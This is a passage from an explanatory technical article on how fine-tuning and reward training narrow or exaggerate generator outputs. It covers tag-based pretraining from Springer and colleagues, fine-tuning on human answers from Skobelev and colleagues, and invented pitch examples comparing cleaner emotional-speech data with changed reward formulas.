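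Fresh human choices are an alternative to synthetic pairs. They include exceptions that a rewriting rule misses, but they cost more. The three rounds of 200 pairs for the Korean call-centre voice were too few to show a clear benefit.

### Changing what the generator imitates

Fixing the reward model doesn't undo habits that the generator has already learned by imitation. The simplest remedy is to delete known tics from the generator's training examples, as OpenAI did with goblins, but new tics may replace them, as happened with the banned character names.

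Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tried to protect variety without listing the habits to avoid. They separate the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and z is a short description of the answer's content, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad". R is how the model chooses a subject, and Q is how it writes about that subject. Fine-tuning on example answers should improve Q, but it also narrows R if the examples cover a narrow range of subjects.

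To keep R broad, the researchers had another language model write such tags for the general text used in initial training, and placed them before each passage. The model learned to predict both the tags and the text. During fine-tuning, tags still came before each example answer, but the model wasn't trained to predict them, so the way it chose subjects stayed mostly the same. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags and then a story that fits them.

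The table shows how varied stories beginning "Once upon a time" are, measured as the average entropy of attributes such as location, genre and the main character's name. Higher entropy means more variety.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With protected tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
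| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The largest model lost about a sixth as much variety as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its variety fell to 7.01 when it wrote stories without tags, so nearly all the benefit depends on choosing a subject first.

The tagging method has to begin in initial training, because adding tags only during fine-tuning left variety close to the ordinary level. Developers therefore can't apply it to a finished model. The largest model tested was very small by current standards. Tags about places and characters protect variety in those features, and there is no reason to think they would reduce jargon or the "not X, but Y" construction. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned only on examples, so later training with rewards could still teach the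 model to prefer lighthouses.

Another option is to fine-tune on what people wrote. In the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, about 3,000 human answers were enough to bring all four models' rate of matching answers within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. Smaller sets could move a model further from the human rate. One model started near it, but early training pushed its rate on an American survey to more than twice the human rate before it recovered.

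The same training also works on models that vary too much. On programming problems, two of the four models initially wrote more varied solutions than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied, while Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples brought variety closer to the human level. These results are compatible because fine-tuning copies the spread of its examples. Skobelev and colleagues used survey answers with the full human spread, while Springer and colleagues used a collection of chatbot answers that lacked it. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the chance of two outputs matching differs from its value in the human data by at most the square root of the divergence between the output and human distributions. With a divergence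 of 0.01, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

Survey questions, however, have only a handful of possible answers, and 3,000 examples would cover far less of the range of human stories or angry voices. A speech generator fine-tuned on actors' speech would still copy their exaggeration.

### What clean data leave unsolved

Filtering and rewriting work only on features that someone has noticed. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected five, but a reward model may have learned many others that nobody has identified. Fine-tuning on human examples doesn't require a list of these features, but a judge can bring the unidentified ones back as soon as training with rewards resumes.

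Curators can also remove too many intense recordings. In the earlier invented example, neutral speech has a pitch variability of 30 Hz, and real angry speech averages 50 Hz with a standard deviation of 12 Hz. Suppose a cautious team deletes every angry clip above 60 Hz because it sounds theatrical. The remaining clips average about 46 Hz, a k of 0.8, so the corpus now understates anger and contains no real rage. It would be safer to keep the intense clips and use them about as often as such anger occurs in ordinary speech. This requires an estimate of that frequency, which a corpus like Test 2 can provide for podcasts.

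A reward that keeps rising pushes the generator too far even when the recordings are perfect. The other invented example lets us directly compare better data with a better reward. The generator starts at 23 Hz, while neutral speech averages 20 Hz, ordinary emotional speech 26 Hz and actors' emotional speech 31 Hz. With a β of 0.1, the best policy's average is as follows.

| Reward | Judge trained on actors | Judge trained on ordinary speech |
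|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 99.4 Hz | 64.7 Hz |
| Label only | 28.7 Hz | 27.0 Hz |

Replacing the actors lowers the log-odds result by a third, to 64.7 Hz, which is still absurdly high. Changing the reward while keeping the actors gives 28.7 Hz, much closer to ordinary emotional speech. Making both changes brings the result within 1 Hz of ordinary emotional speech. The size of the difference depends on β being small, and a label-only reward works here partly because the generator began with a fairly natural voice.

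A ceiling or peak in the reward can stop the voice from getting livelier without limit, but the recordings determine where that ceiling or peak lies. With the log-density reward, a judge trained on actors pulls the generator towards 31 Hz, and one trained on ordinary speech pulls it towards 26 Hz. The reward formula cannot determine which of the two matches how people sound.
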